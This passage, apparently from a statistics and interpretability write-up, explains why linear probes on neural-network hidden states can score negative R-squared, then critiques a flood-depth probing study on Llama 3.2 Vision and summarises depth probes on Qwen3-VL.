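Overfitting of this kind also occurs with real models. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), an unpenalized linear probe on Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, had a mean squared error of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on held-out data. A ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28, so its held-out error was about a quarter lower. In this case, the unpenalized probe's large gap between training and held-out error showed that it had overfitted. In the paper's other test case, the unpenalized probe had the lower error on held-out data too, so leaving out the penalty does not always hurt.

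Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, compared world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. One model represents the state of a simulated robot as a vector of 768 numbers. In a pilot, unregularized probes on this vector had strongly negative R-squared values for some quantities. In response, Vakalis searched over values of λ, using examples held out from the probe's training data, and did not conclude that the model lacked those quantities. Vakalis described unregularized probes as an unfair basis for comparing models.

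Only some of the quantities had negative scores, which fits the formula above. All the probes used the same vectors, so a quantity with a strong linear signal could score well while one with a weak signal fell below zero. In the main comparison, which used standardized features and tuned penalties, Vakalis found seven quantities that probes could predict with an R-squared of at least 0.7 in both models. The pilot used a different version of the model, so this was not a before-and-after test.

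### A different average in the held-out data

The mean predictor in R-squared has an advantage over a probe because it uses the average of the examples being scored, while the probe has to learn an average from its training data. If the two averages differ by d, a probe that always predicts the training average has an R-squared of −(d/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the scored examples. For example, if the water depth averages 20 cm in the training pictures and 30 cm in the held-out pictures, where the standard deviation is 10 cm, that probe scores −1.

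Splitting the data by scene makes such differences more likely. Suppose the average depth varies between streets with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and depth varies within each street with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The average depth of four held-out streets will then typically be about 5 cm away from the average over all streets. Depth across the pictures of those four streets has a standard deviation of about 10 cm, so this chance difference alone lowers R-squared by about 0.25. Adding more pictures of the same four streets wouldn't reduce the difference.

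Some researchers use the training average as the baseline instead. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define the score by comparing a model with a predictor that is trained on the same data but ignores the features and returns that average. Finance has a similar convention. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) compares forecasts of stock returns with the average of past returns. Of the standard predictors it tests individually, only the dividend-price ratio reliably beats that average, and the others have negative scores.

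The choice of baseline can change the score a lot. In the example with a training average of 20 cm and a held-out average of 30 cm, a probe with a typical error of 10 cm has a mean squared error of 100. The held-out average also has a mean squared error of 100, so the usual R-squared is 0. The training average has a mean squared error of 200, because it is also 10 cm too low, so the score against that baseline is 0.5. The second score shows whether, in practice, the probe is better than having no features. A paper should state which baseline it used, particularly if it computed the score with its own code.

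### A narrower range or a new kind of scene

R-squared can be negative on part of the data even when it is positive overall, because the same error in centimeters gives a lower score when the depths vary less. With a typical error of 5 cm, R-squared is 0.75 if the depths have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but 1 − 25/16 = −0.56 on a subset with a standard deviation of 4 cm. This can happen when a researcher reports separate scores for each type of vehicle or each street, since depths within a group usually vary less than depths overall. The probe may be too imprecise to distinguish depths within such a group, even though its error in centimeters is no larger there.

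New kinds of scenes can also change the offset and spread of the predictions. The probe's weights are fixed, so if the hidden states vary more in the new pictures than in the training pictures, the predictions do too. If the relation between hidden states and depth is curved, a straight line fitted at small depths may also be far off at large depths.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give an extreme example in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They rendered scenes of people and animals in two visual styles, underwater and Western, with the same possible layouts. They then trained ridge probes on DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without text, to predict each figure's horizontal position and depth. On the style they were trained on, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions and an R-squared of 0.82. When applied to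 the other style, the average correlation fell to 0.65, but R-squared fell as low as −58.8.

They had already centered the features separately in each style, so a shift in the average probably doesn't explain the low values. They attribute them to a difference in feature scale. For a probe with a correlation of 0.65 and no average error, the decomposition gives a score of −58.8 when a is about 8.4, meaning the predictions are spread more than eight times as widely as the true positions.

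Kutluozen and colleagues then rescaled the probes' output using half of the pictures in the new style. R-squared rose to 0.16 for transfer one way between the styles and 0.31 the other way. The same rescaling gave only 0.01 and 0.02 for an untrained version of the network, so rescaling did not produce the higher scores by itself. The improved scores show that part of the information lies in the same directions in both styles. But rescaling requires true positions from the new style, and without it the original probes would still have been useless there.

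### Small folds

Cross-validation can give negative scores even to the mean predictor, particularly when the folds are small. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher holds out one example at a time and trains on the other n − 1. If the held-out depth is y and the average over all n examples is ȳ, the average of the remaining examples is (nȳ − y)/(n − 1). Its error is

y − (nȳ − y)/(n − 1) = n/(n − 1) × (y − ȳ)

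Each error is thus n/(n − 1) times the example's distance from the overall average. If the researcher collects the n predictions and computes one score for all of them, the result is

R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))²

This is −0.56 for 5 examples, −0.23 for 10 and −0.03 for 80.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains that holding out an example moves the average of the rest away from that example's value. Holding out a deep example, for instance, lowers the average depth of the rest. If a probe always predicts the training average, its predictions therefore have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true values. Probes with little signal tend to predict close to the training average, so their predictions show some of this negative correlation. When Austin and colleagues trained a penalized logistic regression on random labels, it averaged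 0.23 on a ranking measure, where guessing would score 0.5.

As the penalty λ grows, the predictions approach the training average, and their leave-one-out correlation with the true values approaches −1. A researcher who selects λ by correlation would therefore reject strong penalties even when they suit the data best. Austin and colleagues report a bias of this kind against stronger regularization. Squared error is a safer criterion because leaving one point out raises the mean predictor's squared error only by a factor of (n/(n − 1))².

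A better baseline largely removes the negative R-squared. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that a baseline learned from n examples has an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the variance, because the average it predicts is only an estimate. If the denominator of R-squared includes this factor and uses the usual unbiased estimate of the variance, the leave-one-out score of the mean predictor becomes −1/(n² − 1). For 10 examples, that is −0.01 instead of −0.23.

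Computing R-squared separately in each fold and then averaging is worse. Each small fold has its own average, and the denominator measures distances from that average, which happens to fit the fold well. If the depths are normally distributed, the expected score of a probe that always predicts the training average is

−(1 + m/n) / (m − 3)

where m is the number of examples in the fold and n the number in the training data. With 50 pictures in ten folds of 5, this is −0.56. If the researcher instead pools all 50 predictions before computing R-squared, the same probe scores about −0.04. In simulations with 20 to 100 examples, Hawinkel and colleagues found a strong downward bias when they averaged scores that used each fold's own variance, and some of it remained at 100 examples. Pooling removed it.

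In very small folds, the score also depends on how the software handles special cases. R-squared is undefined for a single example, so scikit-learn returns NaN. If all the true values in a fold are equal, the denominator is zero, and scikit-learn by default returns 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for any others. A fold of dry streets could therefore contribute a 0 to the average, while an almost identical fold in which one street has 1 cm of water could contribute a very large negative number.

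### A few large errors

R-squared uses squared errors, so one bad prediction can outweigh many good ones. Suppose 100 held-out depths have a standard deviation of 10 cm, so that always predicting their mean gives a total squared error of 10,000. If 99 of a probe's predictions are each off by 5 cm, their squared errors sum to 2,475, and R-squared would be about 0.75 if the last prediction were exact. If the last prediction is instead off by 100 cm, it adds 10,000 to the total, and R-squared falls to about −0.25.

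Standardizing nearly constant features can cause such errors. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026), which probes small networks for the intermediate results of a computation, guards against this by dropping features that are active in fewer than 10 of the probe's training examples. It also reports negative R-squared values instead of replacing them with zero. This is good practice because zeros would hide the difference between a probe that did as well as predicting the average and one that failed badly.

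A median error in centimeters or a rank correlation will usually show whether the problem is confined to a few pictures. Another test is to limit the predictions to the range of depths in the training data. If this turns a negative score into a clearly positive one, extreme predictions were responsible. The researcher should still report the original score.

### Averages over several quantities

A probe may predict several quantities at once, such as an object's horizontal position, height and depth. By default, scikit-learn computes R-squared for each quantity and returns the unweighted average. R-squared has no lower limit, so one badly predicted quantity can make the average negative. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −3 average to −0.43, although the probe predicts two of the three quantities well.

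The software can instead weight each score by the variance of its quantity, but the weighted average then depends on the units. If one quantity has a variance of 100 and a score of 0.8, and another has a variance of 1 and a score of −2, the plain average is −0.6 and the weighted average is 0.77. Changing the second quantity's unit from meters to centimeters would multiply its variance by 10,000 and bring the weighted average close to −2. Reporting a separate score for each quantity avoids the problems of both averages.

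The same problem affects averages over layers, random splits and prompts. If R-squared is 0.5 on nine splits and −8 on the tenth, the average is −0.35. A median or a plot of all ten values would show that the probe usually works.

### What the right penalty should achieve

A ridge probe with a large enough penalty λ predicts close to the training average for every input. If the training and held-out averages are similar, this gives a held-out R-squared close to zero, whatever the hidden states contain. A probe that scores −0.3 has done worse than this, so its penalty may be too weak or its held-out data may differ from its training data. A lack of signal in the hidden states can contribute to such a score but is not enough to explain it.

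A penalty that seems strong may have almost no effect on long vectors. If the loss sums the squared errors and the 4,096 features are standardized and uncorrelated, a penalty of λ multiplies the predictions' distance from the average by about 4,096/(4,096 + λ). A λ of 1 shrinks that distance by only 0.02%. A λ of 1,000 shrinks it by about 20%, which would change the expected R-squared from −0.10 to −0.07 in the case with 384 examples and no signal. A λ of 100,000 shrinks it by 96% and brings R-squared to almost exactly zero.

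A penalty search should therefore include larger values of λ for longer vectors. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compares how well probes predict facts about the world from different kinds of text representations. It uses values of λ up to 1,000 for some of its ridge probes and up to 100,000 for those on language-model activations.

Results from plant biology show how well a tuned penalty can work in a similar situation. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted five traits of rapeseed plants and five of maize plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, with about 60 plants of each species. They used elastic net, which is similar to ridge regression but can also set weights to exactly zero, and chose the penalty by cross-validation. R-squared was 0.72 for leaf width in rapeseed. It was negative for three traits, but the lowest value was only −0.02.

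Those three scores were also quite uncertain. The score for the width of the rapeseed root system, for example, had a 95% confidence interval of −0.35 to 0.31. With 60 examples, a moderately useful predictor could still score just below zero.

Tuning can still select too weak a penalty if pictures of the same street appear in both the fitting and validation data, so the folds used to choose λ should also keep all pictures of a street together.

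Too strong a penalty lowers R-squared toward zero but not far below it. Kutluozen and colleagues saw this in an untrained version of DINOv3, whose features vary less than those of the trained model. With a fixed penalty, probes on the untrained network averaged an R-squared of 0.33 within one style. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the average to 0.66. The fixed penalty had exaggerated the difference between the trained and untrained networks.

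### Diagnosing a negative score

| Cause | Typical symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or penalized constant | R-squared is negative on the training data too | Refit with an unpenalized constant |
| Fitting noise | Near-perfect training score, held-out correlation near zero, widely varying predictions | Try much larger values of λ and fewer features |
| Real signal with too much spread | Positive correlation r, but a is more than 2r | Rescale the predictions using separate labeled examples |
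| Different averages | R-squared is far below explained variance | Compare the training and held-out averages, and score the training average as a predictor |
| Narrow range of depths | The error in centimeters is no larger than elsewhere | Report the error and the standard deviation of the depths |
| New kind of scene | Good scores on new pictures of the old kind, poor scores on the new kind | Compare the spread of hidden states and predictions in both |
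| Small folds | The average of the fold scores is far below the pooled score | Score the mean predictor with the same folds |
| A few large errors | Small median error, with most of the squared error in a few pictures | Inspect those pictures and limit the predictions to the training range |
| Averaging over quantities or splits | Some scores are high and one is very low | Report each score, or the median |

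Several causes may be present at once. The decomposition shows how much of the loss comes from the offset and how much from the spread, but not what caused either. For example, a spread that is too large could come from a weak penalty or a new kind of scene.

A negative R-squared shows only that the probe did worse than predicting the average on these examples, not that the hidden states lack depth information. Hawinkel and colleagues give three possible reasons for a negative score: the features may contain too little information, there may be too few examples to fit the predictor, or the type of predictor may be wrong for the task. Only the first reason concerns the hidden states, and only those at the layer and position the researcher chose to read.

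The evidence that there is no linear signal is stronger if the researcher has tuned the penalty over a wide range, the held-out scenes resemble the training scenes, the correlation is close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, and the score doesn't improve with more training examples. R-squared should then be near zero.

Zero is also sometimes the wrong baseline. To see how a probe scores when there is nothing to learn, a researcher can shuffle the training depths among the pictures, refit the probe and score it again. Hawinkel and colleagues note that the expected R-squared is then below zero. In the example with 384 pictures, 4,096 features and no penalty, a probe trained on shuffled depths would score about −0.10, while one trained on the true depths would score −0.005 if the signal accounted for half of the variance in depth. With enough held-out pictures to separate the two values,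 the −0.005 would be evidence that the hidden states contain information about depth.

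## A published case: flood depth in Llama 3.2 Vision

The flood-depth probes come from a project to measure street flooding from ordinary pictures. Navigation apps mostly rely on reports that a road is closed, but a few centimeters of water can matter to a driver. Fuad and colleagues cite a risk of battery failure in electric cars above roughly 15 to 25 cm. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision to estimate depth, compared its hidden states before and after, and used the comparison to argue that most of its layers need no training. Their paper dates from August 2026. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026) reported the same probe scores that March, along with experiments that the August paper leaves out.

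### The images and the fine-tuning

Real flood photographs rarely come with a measured depth, so the researchers rendered about 2.81 million street scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. The scenes cover seven vehicle types, four weather and lighting conditions, and depths from 0 to 40 cm. About 1.7 million show a single vehicle, with depth in 5 cm steps, and the rest show several vehicles, with depth in 1 cm steps.

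The researchers tuned the 11-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. The corrections apply to the attention weights in all 40 layers of the language model and have 54.4 million trainable numbers, about 0.5% of the model's size. The researchers left the image encoder unchanged. They trained the model first on 340,416 single-vehicle images and then on nine batches of 30,000 multi-vehicle images. According to the March preprint, the training prompt gave the vehicle's tire height and ground clearance, and the model had to answer with a line of code containing the depth as a whole number.

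The researchers used 480 synthetic images for the probes, all held out from this training, with five for each combination of three vehicle sizes, four weather conditions and eight depths (5 to 40 cm in 5 cm steps). Each depth appears equally often with each vehicle size and weather condition, so a probe can't predict depth by recognizing a bus or a rainy street.

### The probe scores

For both the base model and the tuned one, the researchers trained a ridge probe at each of the eight cross-attention layers, through which the picture enters the language model.

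| Layer | Base R² | Base average error (cm) | Tuned R² | Tuned average error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.301 | 9.81 | −0.317 | 9.86 |
| 8 | −0.322 | 9.40 | −0.270 | 9.41 |
| 13 | −0.333 | 9.22 | −0.324 | 9.54 |
| 18 | −0.305 | 8.95 | −0.355 | 9.68 |
| 23 | −0.259 | 8.77 | 0.513 | 5.02 |
| 28 | −0.200 | 8.37 | 0.559 | 4.69 |
| 33 | −0.232 | 8.34 | 0.553 | 4.58 |
| 38 | −0.305 | 8.51 | 0.551 | 4.52 |

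In their preprint, Fuad and Qian take a negative R-squared to indicate that the hidden states don't encode the target beyond a trivial baseline. On this reading, depth is not linearly decodable anywhere in the base model, and fine-tuning makes it decodable from layer 23 onward.

The August paper also compares the two models' hidden states on the same pictures, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states match apart from rotation and overall scale. The models differ most in layers 13 to 22, and CKA is lowest at layer 17, at 0.395, although the probes at layers 13 and 18 fail to predict depth. Fuad and colleagues conclude that tuning has two stages, in which the middle layers reorganize visual information and the layers from 23 onward turn it into a depth estimate.

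In the tuned model, R-squared rises by 0.868 between layers 18 and 23, from −0.355 to 0.513. The paper gives this increase as 0.772, which is the difference in R-squared between the base and tuned models at layer 23.

The exact layer is also uncertain. Depth could have become decodable at any layer from 19 to 23, because layers 19 to 22 received corrections during tuning too, and the table has no scores for them.

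### Average error and squared error disagree

The negative scores can be expressed as errors in centimeters because the eight depths are equally common in the 480 images. The average depth is 22.5 cm and the variance is 25 × (8² − 1)/12 = 131.25 cm², so the standard deviation is 11.5 cm. The mean predictor is off by 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 or 17.5 cm, each equally often, so its average absolute error is 10 cm.

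If the scored images keep this balance, every probe on the base model had a smaller average absolute error than the mean predictor, though its mean squared error was larger. At layer 33, an R-squared of −0.232 implies a mean squared error of 1.232 × 131.25 = 162, which is a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 12.7 cm, while the average absolute error was 8.34 cm.

A gap that wide suggests some errors were very large. For example, both figures would result if 90% of the predictions were off by about 5 cm and 10% by about 37 cm. The worst 10% would then have to lie outside the range from 5 to 40 cm, so limiting the predictions to that range would raise R-squared.

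The average errors also suggest that the base model's hidden states contain some depth information. Guessing the same depth every time gives an average error of at least 10 cm on this data, so predictions unrelated to depth should be expected to do no better. If a probe had fitted only noise and its predictions were normally distributed, an R-squared of −0.30 would correspond to an average error of about 10.9 cm. The base model's probes did better than that at every layer, and their average error fell from each probed layer to the next until layer 33, while R-squared had no such steady trend.

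The strength of this evidence depends on how many images the researchers scored. At layer 33, the two error figures imply that the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 9.6 cm. If the researchers scored 96 images, a fifth of the total, the average error would have a standard error of about 1 cm, and the 1.7 cm advantage over the mean predictor could be due to chance. If they scored all 480, the standard error would be about 0.4 cm, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. At layer 3, the advantage is only 0.2 cm, which is compatible with no signal in either case.

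Large errors would also make R-squared unstable. In the example where one error in ten is near 37 cm, R-squared would have a standard error of roughly 0.3 when computed on 96 scored images. Several of the base model's scores would then be within one standard error of zero.

The tuned model's probes probably had some large errors too. At layer 38, an R-squared of 0.551 implies an RMSE of 7.7 cm, compared with an average absolute error of 4.52 cm. The probing method may therefore have lowered R-squared in both models.

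### What the paper leaves out about the probes

Fuad and colleagues do not state the reading position, the value of λ, how they split the images, or how uncertain the scores are. The March preprint doesn't include these details either.

Ridge regression with an unpenalized constant can't have a negative R-squared on its training data, so the scores presumably come from held-out images. If the researchers held out a fifth, they trained each probe on 384 images. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* identifies the language model inside Llama 3.2 Vision as Llama 3.1. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of that model's hidden states as 4,096. Each probe would then have had more than ten weights per training image.

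A weak penalty easily produces negative scores in this setting. Twelve of the sixteen probes scored between −0.355 and −0.200. A strong enough penalty would have brought all twelve close to zero, unless the training and held-out images had different average depths. Holding out one vehicle size or one kind of weather wouldn't have changed the average depth, because the design balances depth within each, but it could have changed the hidden states and so caused large errors.

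The reading position is harder to establish, but in this model it must be one or more text tokens. The preprint's CKA comparison is undefined at layers 0 to 2, which would happen if the hidden states there were identical for every picture, leaving no variation to compare. If so, the researchers used the same prompt for every picture, or at least read a token that comes before any part of the prompt that varied. The probes may have used different tokens from the CKA comparison, however.

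The choice of token could matter a great deal. If the model has to write an opening bracket and a label before the number, it only has to predict the bracket at the last prompt token. The base model might not compute the depth until several tokens later, while the tuned model might compute it earlier after training on hundreds of thousands of examples in the same format. A probe at the last prompt token would then show a large difference between the models even if both had the depth available when they wrote the number.

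Chowdhury and colleagues found that probe scores in Llama 3.1 itself depended strongly on token position. They gave the model a list of 29 numbers in which the steps from one number to the next begin to repeat. To continue the list, the model had to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number. A linear probe recovered that step with an R-squared above 0.8 at the token where the step first occurred. At the last number in the list, probes for the same step had a negative R-squared, even though the model's own predictions had an R-squared of 0.996.

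The size of those negative scores means little, because the probes had no regularization penalty and only 4,500 training examples for 4,096 features. Still, someone who had probed only the last number would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the step.

### The models' own answers

The base model's own answers have a reported R-squared of 0.612, higher than the best probe score on the tuned model, 0.559. If the 0.612 is correct, the base model must hold a good deal of depth information at the token from which it produces its answer.

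*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) goes further and argues that anything that influences the output must be linearly encoded at the end of the network, because only a linear output layer remains. This doesn't quite guarantee that a linear probe will predict depth well. The output layer computes a separate score for each number, and the model typically outputs the number with the highest score. This can work even if the hidden states for increasing depths lie along a curve.

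But the figure of 0.612 is itself doubtful. The paper doesn't describe the images used to obtain it, and the March preprint contains much worse results. Fuad and Qian tried seven prompts on 4,971 synthetic images, and the best gave an average error of 14.07 cm. That is worse than the error of about 10 cm that the mean predictor would get on evenly spread depths.

The two results can't both describe the same answers. An average error of 14.07 cm means a mean squared error of at least 14.07² = 198. For R-squared to be 0.612, the variance of the depths would have to be at least 198/0.388 = 510, but depths between 0 and 40 cm can't have a variance above 400. The preprint also mentions a test on 1,000 images in which the base model's best prompt had an average error of 4.28 cm, which would be compatible with an R-squared of 0.612. Without knowing which result is representative, it's hard to say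 whether the base model's answers contradict its probe scores. Of the two, only an R-squared of 0.612 would contradict the claim that the model lacks depth information.

The tuned model's answers had an R-squared of 0.951, far above that of any of its probes. This comparison is also imperfect, because the answers were for multi-vehicle scenes and the probes used single-vehicle scenes. For single-vehicle scenes, the August paper gives only the result after the first phase of training, an RMSE of 7.38 cm, which is close to the 7.7 cm implied for the best probes. The tuned model's R-squared on the probe images may therefore have been much lower than 0.951.

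### Checking R-squared against the reported errors

We can recalculate R-squared from the RMSE when we know the mix of depths in the test images. The single-vehicle test set has nine equally common depths from 0 to 40 cm, with a variance of 166.67. The multi-vehicle sets have every whole-number depth from 1 to 40 cm equally often, with a variance of 133.25.

| Model | RMSE (cm) | Reported R² | R² from RMSE and design |
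|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, after single-vehicle training | 7.38 | 0.872 | 0.673 |
| Tuned, final | 1.97 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Five-layer version | 2.64 | 0.931 | 0.948 |
| Six-layer version | 2.51 | 0.937 | 0.953 |

The first reported value is impossible for these depths, because an RMSE of 7.38 cm and an R-squared of 0.872 imply a variance of 426, again above the maximum of 400. The other three values are slightly too low for the stated design, so those discrepancies don't make the models look better than they are.

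Four trial versions in the March preprint were tested on 960 images, and three of the R-squared values match the balanced variance of 131.25 to within rounding. The probe table can't be checked this way because it gives no RMSE. If its R-squared values contain an error like the one in the first row, the argument about very large probe errors would fail, although the average errors would still be below 10 cm.

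### How the researchers chose the layers

The abstract of the August paper describes two smaller tuned versions, which train only the "top 5" and "top 6" causally relevant cross-attention layers, but the body describes a different procedure. Fuad and colleagues first ranked the layers by the average of five measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1. They then decided the ranking didn't point to a simple cutoff, searched over combinations of layers, and kept two that performed best on validation data. They don't say how many combinations they trained.

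| Layer | Composite score | Rank | "Logit lens" score | Five-layer version | Six-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.768 | 1 | 0.939 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 0.679 | 2 | 0.786 | Yes | Yes |
| 28 | 0.615 | 3 | 0.490 | No | Yes |
| 33 | 0.512 | 4 | 0.500 | Yes | Yes |
| 38 | 0.505 | 5 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 0.457 | 6 | 0.000 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.331 | 7 | 0.970 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.180 | 8 | 0.316 | No | No |

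The five-layer version includes layer 8, which ranks seventh, and leaves out layer 28, which ranks third. The probe results don't support this choice, because layer 8 has a negative R-squared in both models and layer 28 has the tuned model's highest score.

The column labeled "logit lens" seems to explain the selection better than the composite score does. The five layers with the highest values in this column are the ones in the five-layer version, and the top six are the ones in the six-layer version. But the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into scores for words in the vocabulary, produced only incoherent word fragments at layers 8 and 23, so it is hard to see why these layers score above 0.9. The March preprint lists the same eight numbers under the heading "Ablation Freq."

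Those frequencies come from an experiment that the August paper doesn't mention. For each of 383 combinations of conditions, such as prompt, weather and depth, Fuad and Qian tried every subset of the eight cross-attention layers and kept the one with the lowest error. The average error fell from 12.46 cm with all layers to 4.76 cm with the chosen subsets. There are 255 subsets, so picking the best one after seeing the results would lower the error even if the layers were interchangeable. The preprint doesn't test the chosen subsets on new images. It does report that layer 13 appeared unusually rarely in the chosen subsets, which may be a real effect.

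Showing that a layer is causally relevant requires an intervention, such as changing a hidden state or disabling the layer, to see how the answer changes. None of the analyses in the August paper does this. The March preprint comes closer with its subset experiment. It also mentions that blocking layer 13 lowers the tuned model's error by 0.55 cm, but it doesn't describe how the layer was blocked.

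Fuad and Qian also tested their ranking by training a version with only layers 3 and 13. It reached an R-squared of 0.353, compared with 0.600 for layers 18, 23 and 38 and 0.711 for the six-layer version. This is the order they predicted, but the better versions also had more layers and more trainable weights. Comparing sets of equal size would have isolated the effect of the choice of layers. Even then, the results would show which layers are useful to train, not which ones carry depth information in the model as it stands.

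Most of the reduction in trainable weights comes from leaving out the 32 ordinary layers, for which the paper reports no probe scores, rather than from choosing five of the eight cross-attention layers. The five-layer version trains 6.55 million weights (1.31 million per layer), 88% fewer than the full version. At the same number per layer, training all eight cross-attention layers would involve about 10.5 million weights, which is already 81% fewer.

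The smaller versions work fairly well. According to the August paper, the five-layer version is within 5 cm of the true depth 95.1% of the time and the six-layer version 95.8%, compared with 97.6% for the full version, although their average error is about twice the full version's. The March preprint gave the same 95.1% and 95.8% as projections while training was still in progress. The August paper presents them as measured results on 5,000 test images and doesn't comment on the match.

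### What holds up, and what to rerun

From layer 23 onward, the tuned model's R-squared is 0.76 to 0.86 higher than the base model's, and its average error is 3.7 to 4.0 cm lower. Both models went through the same probing procedure, so a weak penalty or an awkward split alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Fine-tuning clearly made depth easier to predict with this kind of probe.

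It is less clear whether tuning created the depth information or made existing information more prominent. The base model's hidden states have to support descriptions of anything in the picture, and depth may account for only a small part of their variation. The tuned model was trained to give a single number. If depth came to account for much more of the variation in its hidden states, a poorly regularized probe could find it with 384 examples, even if it had missed a weaker version in the base model. Untuned models can hold depth in a linear form, since Dan recovered it from Qwen3-VL with high accuracy, though from image tokens that Llama 3.2 Vision doesn't have.

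The following reruns would help to separate these possibilities:

- Read the hidden states at several tokens, including the last token of the prompt and the one just before the number in the answer, and report all 40 layers.
- Choose λ separately for each layer within the training data, with candidates up to at least 100,000, and keep images from the same scene together.
- Report the correlation, the training score, and R-squared after limiting predictions to the range from 5 to 40 cm. Confidence intervals could come from resampling scenes, which Dan does 1,000 times.
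- Use more images. The March preprint describes 9,600 single-vehicle images in the same balanced design, 20 times as many as the probes used. The penalty would still need tuning, because an unpenalized probe with 4,096 uninformative features and 7,680 training images would be expected to score about −1.1.
- Score the answers of both models on the images used for the probes, with the same prompt.
- Refit the probes with shuffled depths, and test them with the picture replaced but the prompt unchanged, as Zou and Marttinen do for depth order.
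- Disable or alter individual layers and measure the effect on the answers.
- Compare the selected five layers with the top five by composite score, with random sets of five, and with all eight, using the same training data throughout.

If the base model's R-squared stayed near zero at every token and layer with 9,600 images and a well-chosen penalty, that would be good evidence that depth is not linearly decodable before tuning. A clearly positive score would show that the original probes had missed depth information already present in the base model.

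## What probes have recovered from vision-language models

In CueClash, Dan's benchmark, probes recovered depth from Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning. The benchmark tests whether a model's answers reflect the three-dimensional scene or only the flat picture of it.

### Depth in Qwen3-VL

Each CueClash scene contains four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders or cones on a gray plane. The model judges statements about five relations: whether one object is closer than another, whether it is taller, whether two objects touch, whether one lies between two others, and whether one would fit through the gap between two others. For each relation, Dan chose a simple visual cue, such as comparing widths in pixels to judge whether an object fits. In one scene, a pink cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is much nearer the camera. On the ground, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube is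 1.12, so the cube fits. Each cue gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements, so a model that relied only on the cues would score 50%.

Even strong models make more mistakes when the cue is wrong. On the medium-difficulty scenes, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 96.0% of the time when the cue was right and 61.0% of the time when the cue was wrong. When Dan gave GPT-5.5 the objects' ground coordinates and the exact definition of each relation, it made no mistakes.

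GPT-5.5's hidden states aren't public, so Dan probed two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Dan used ridge probes to predict each object's depth, relative to the average for its scene, from the object's averaged image tokens. The data covered 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes. Dan kept all objects from a scene in the same cross-validation fold and searched for λ between 0.1 and 100,000.

| What the predictor reads | R-squared for depth |
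|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 0 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 16 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 0 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 28 | 0.89 |
| Exact pixel measurements, ridge regression | 0.87 |
| Boxes around the visible objects, ridge regression | 0.86 |
| Exact pixel measurements, boosted trees | 0.95 |

Layer 0 is the input to the language model, so in the 4B model most of the signal is present before the language model does any processing. The rise to 0.93 does not necessarily mean that the language model computes depth, because Qwen3-VL adds more features from the vision encoder at the next three layers.

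Probes trained only on the easy and medium scenes also worked on harder scenes, with an R-squared of 0.79 for the 4B model and 0.78 for the 8B model. In the harder scenes, the camera typically looks down at about 15 degrees, compared with about 35 degrees in the medium scenes. Centering depth within each scene probably helped, since it removes any error in a scene's average.

Probes can also recover depth from text tokens. At the last token of an object's name in the statement, a probe on the 4B model had an R-squared of 0.00 at layer 0, before any image information has reached that token, and 0.88 at layer 20. An untuned model can therefore represent depth linearly at a text token. Llama 3.2 Vision would have to do this too, but it takes in images differently from Qwen3-VL.

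### What the picture alone gives away

These scores are less impressive because depth is easy to work out from the picture. In CueClash, every object stands on the same flat ground, so farther objects appear higher up. An object's depth correlates at −0.94 with its row in the picture, so the row alone explains about 88% of the variance in depth.

To see what the hidden states add, Dan trained models that used only exact measurements of each object in the picture, such as its box, its visible area and the image position of its base. Ridge regression on these measurements scored 0.87, below the probe's 0.93, but boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored 0.95.

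The two readers differ partly because the relation between picture and depth is curved. For a level camera at height H with a focal length of f pixels, a ground point that appears v pixels below the horizon lies at

depth = fH / v

If fH is 3,000, points 200, 300 and 600 pixels below the horizon are 15, 10 and 5 units away, so equal steps in depth are very unequal steps in the picture. The CueClash cameras tilt downward and vary between scenes, which complicates the formula but doesn't make it linear. Dan gave the ridge reader squares and products of the measurements, so it could fit some of the curve. The trees can fit it more closely, and they also received averages over each scene's objects, from which they could estimate the camera's position.

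The hidden states predicted 48% of the depth variance that the ridge reader left unexplained. The trees, which used the same kind of measurements as the ridge reader, did better than the probe. The hidden states therefore probably helped because depth is closer to linear in them than in raw pixel coordinates, not because they contain knowledge of the scene beyond the measurements. The probe shows that the language model receives the depth information in the picture, but not that it builds a three-dimensional layout.

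### Height in the frame

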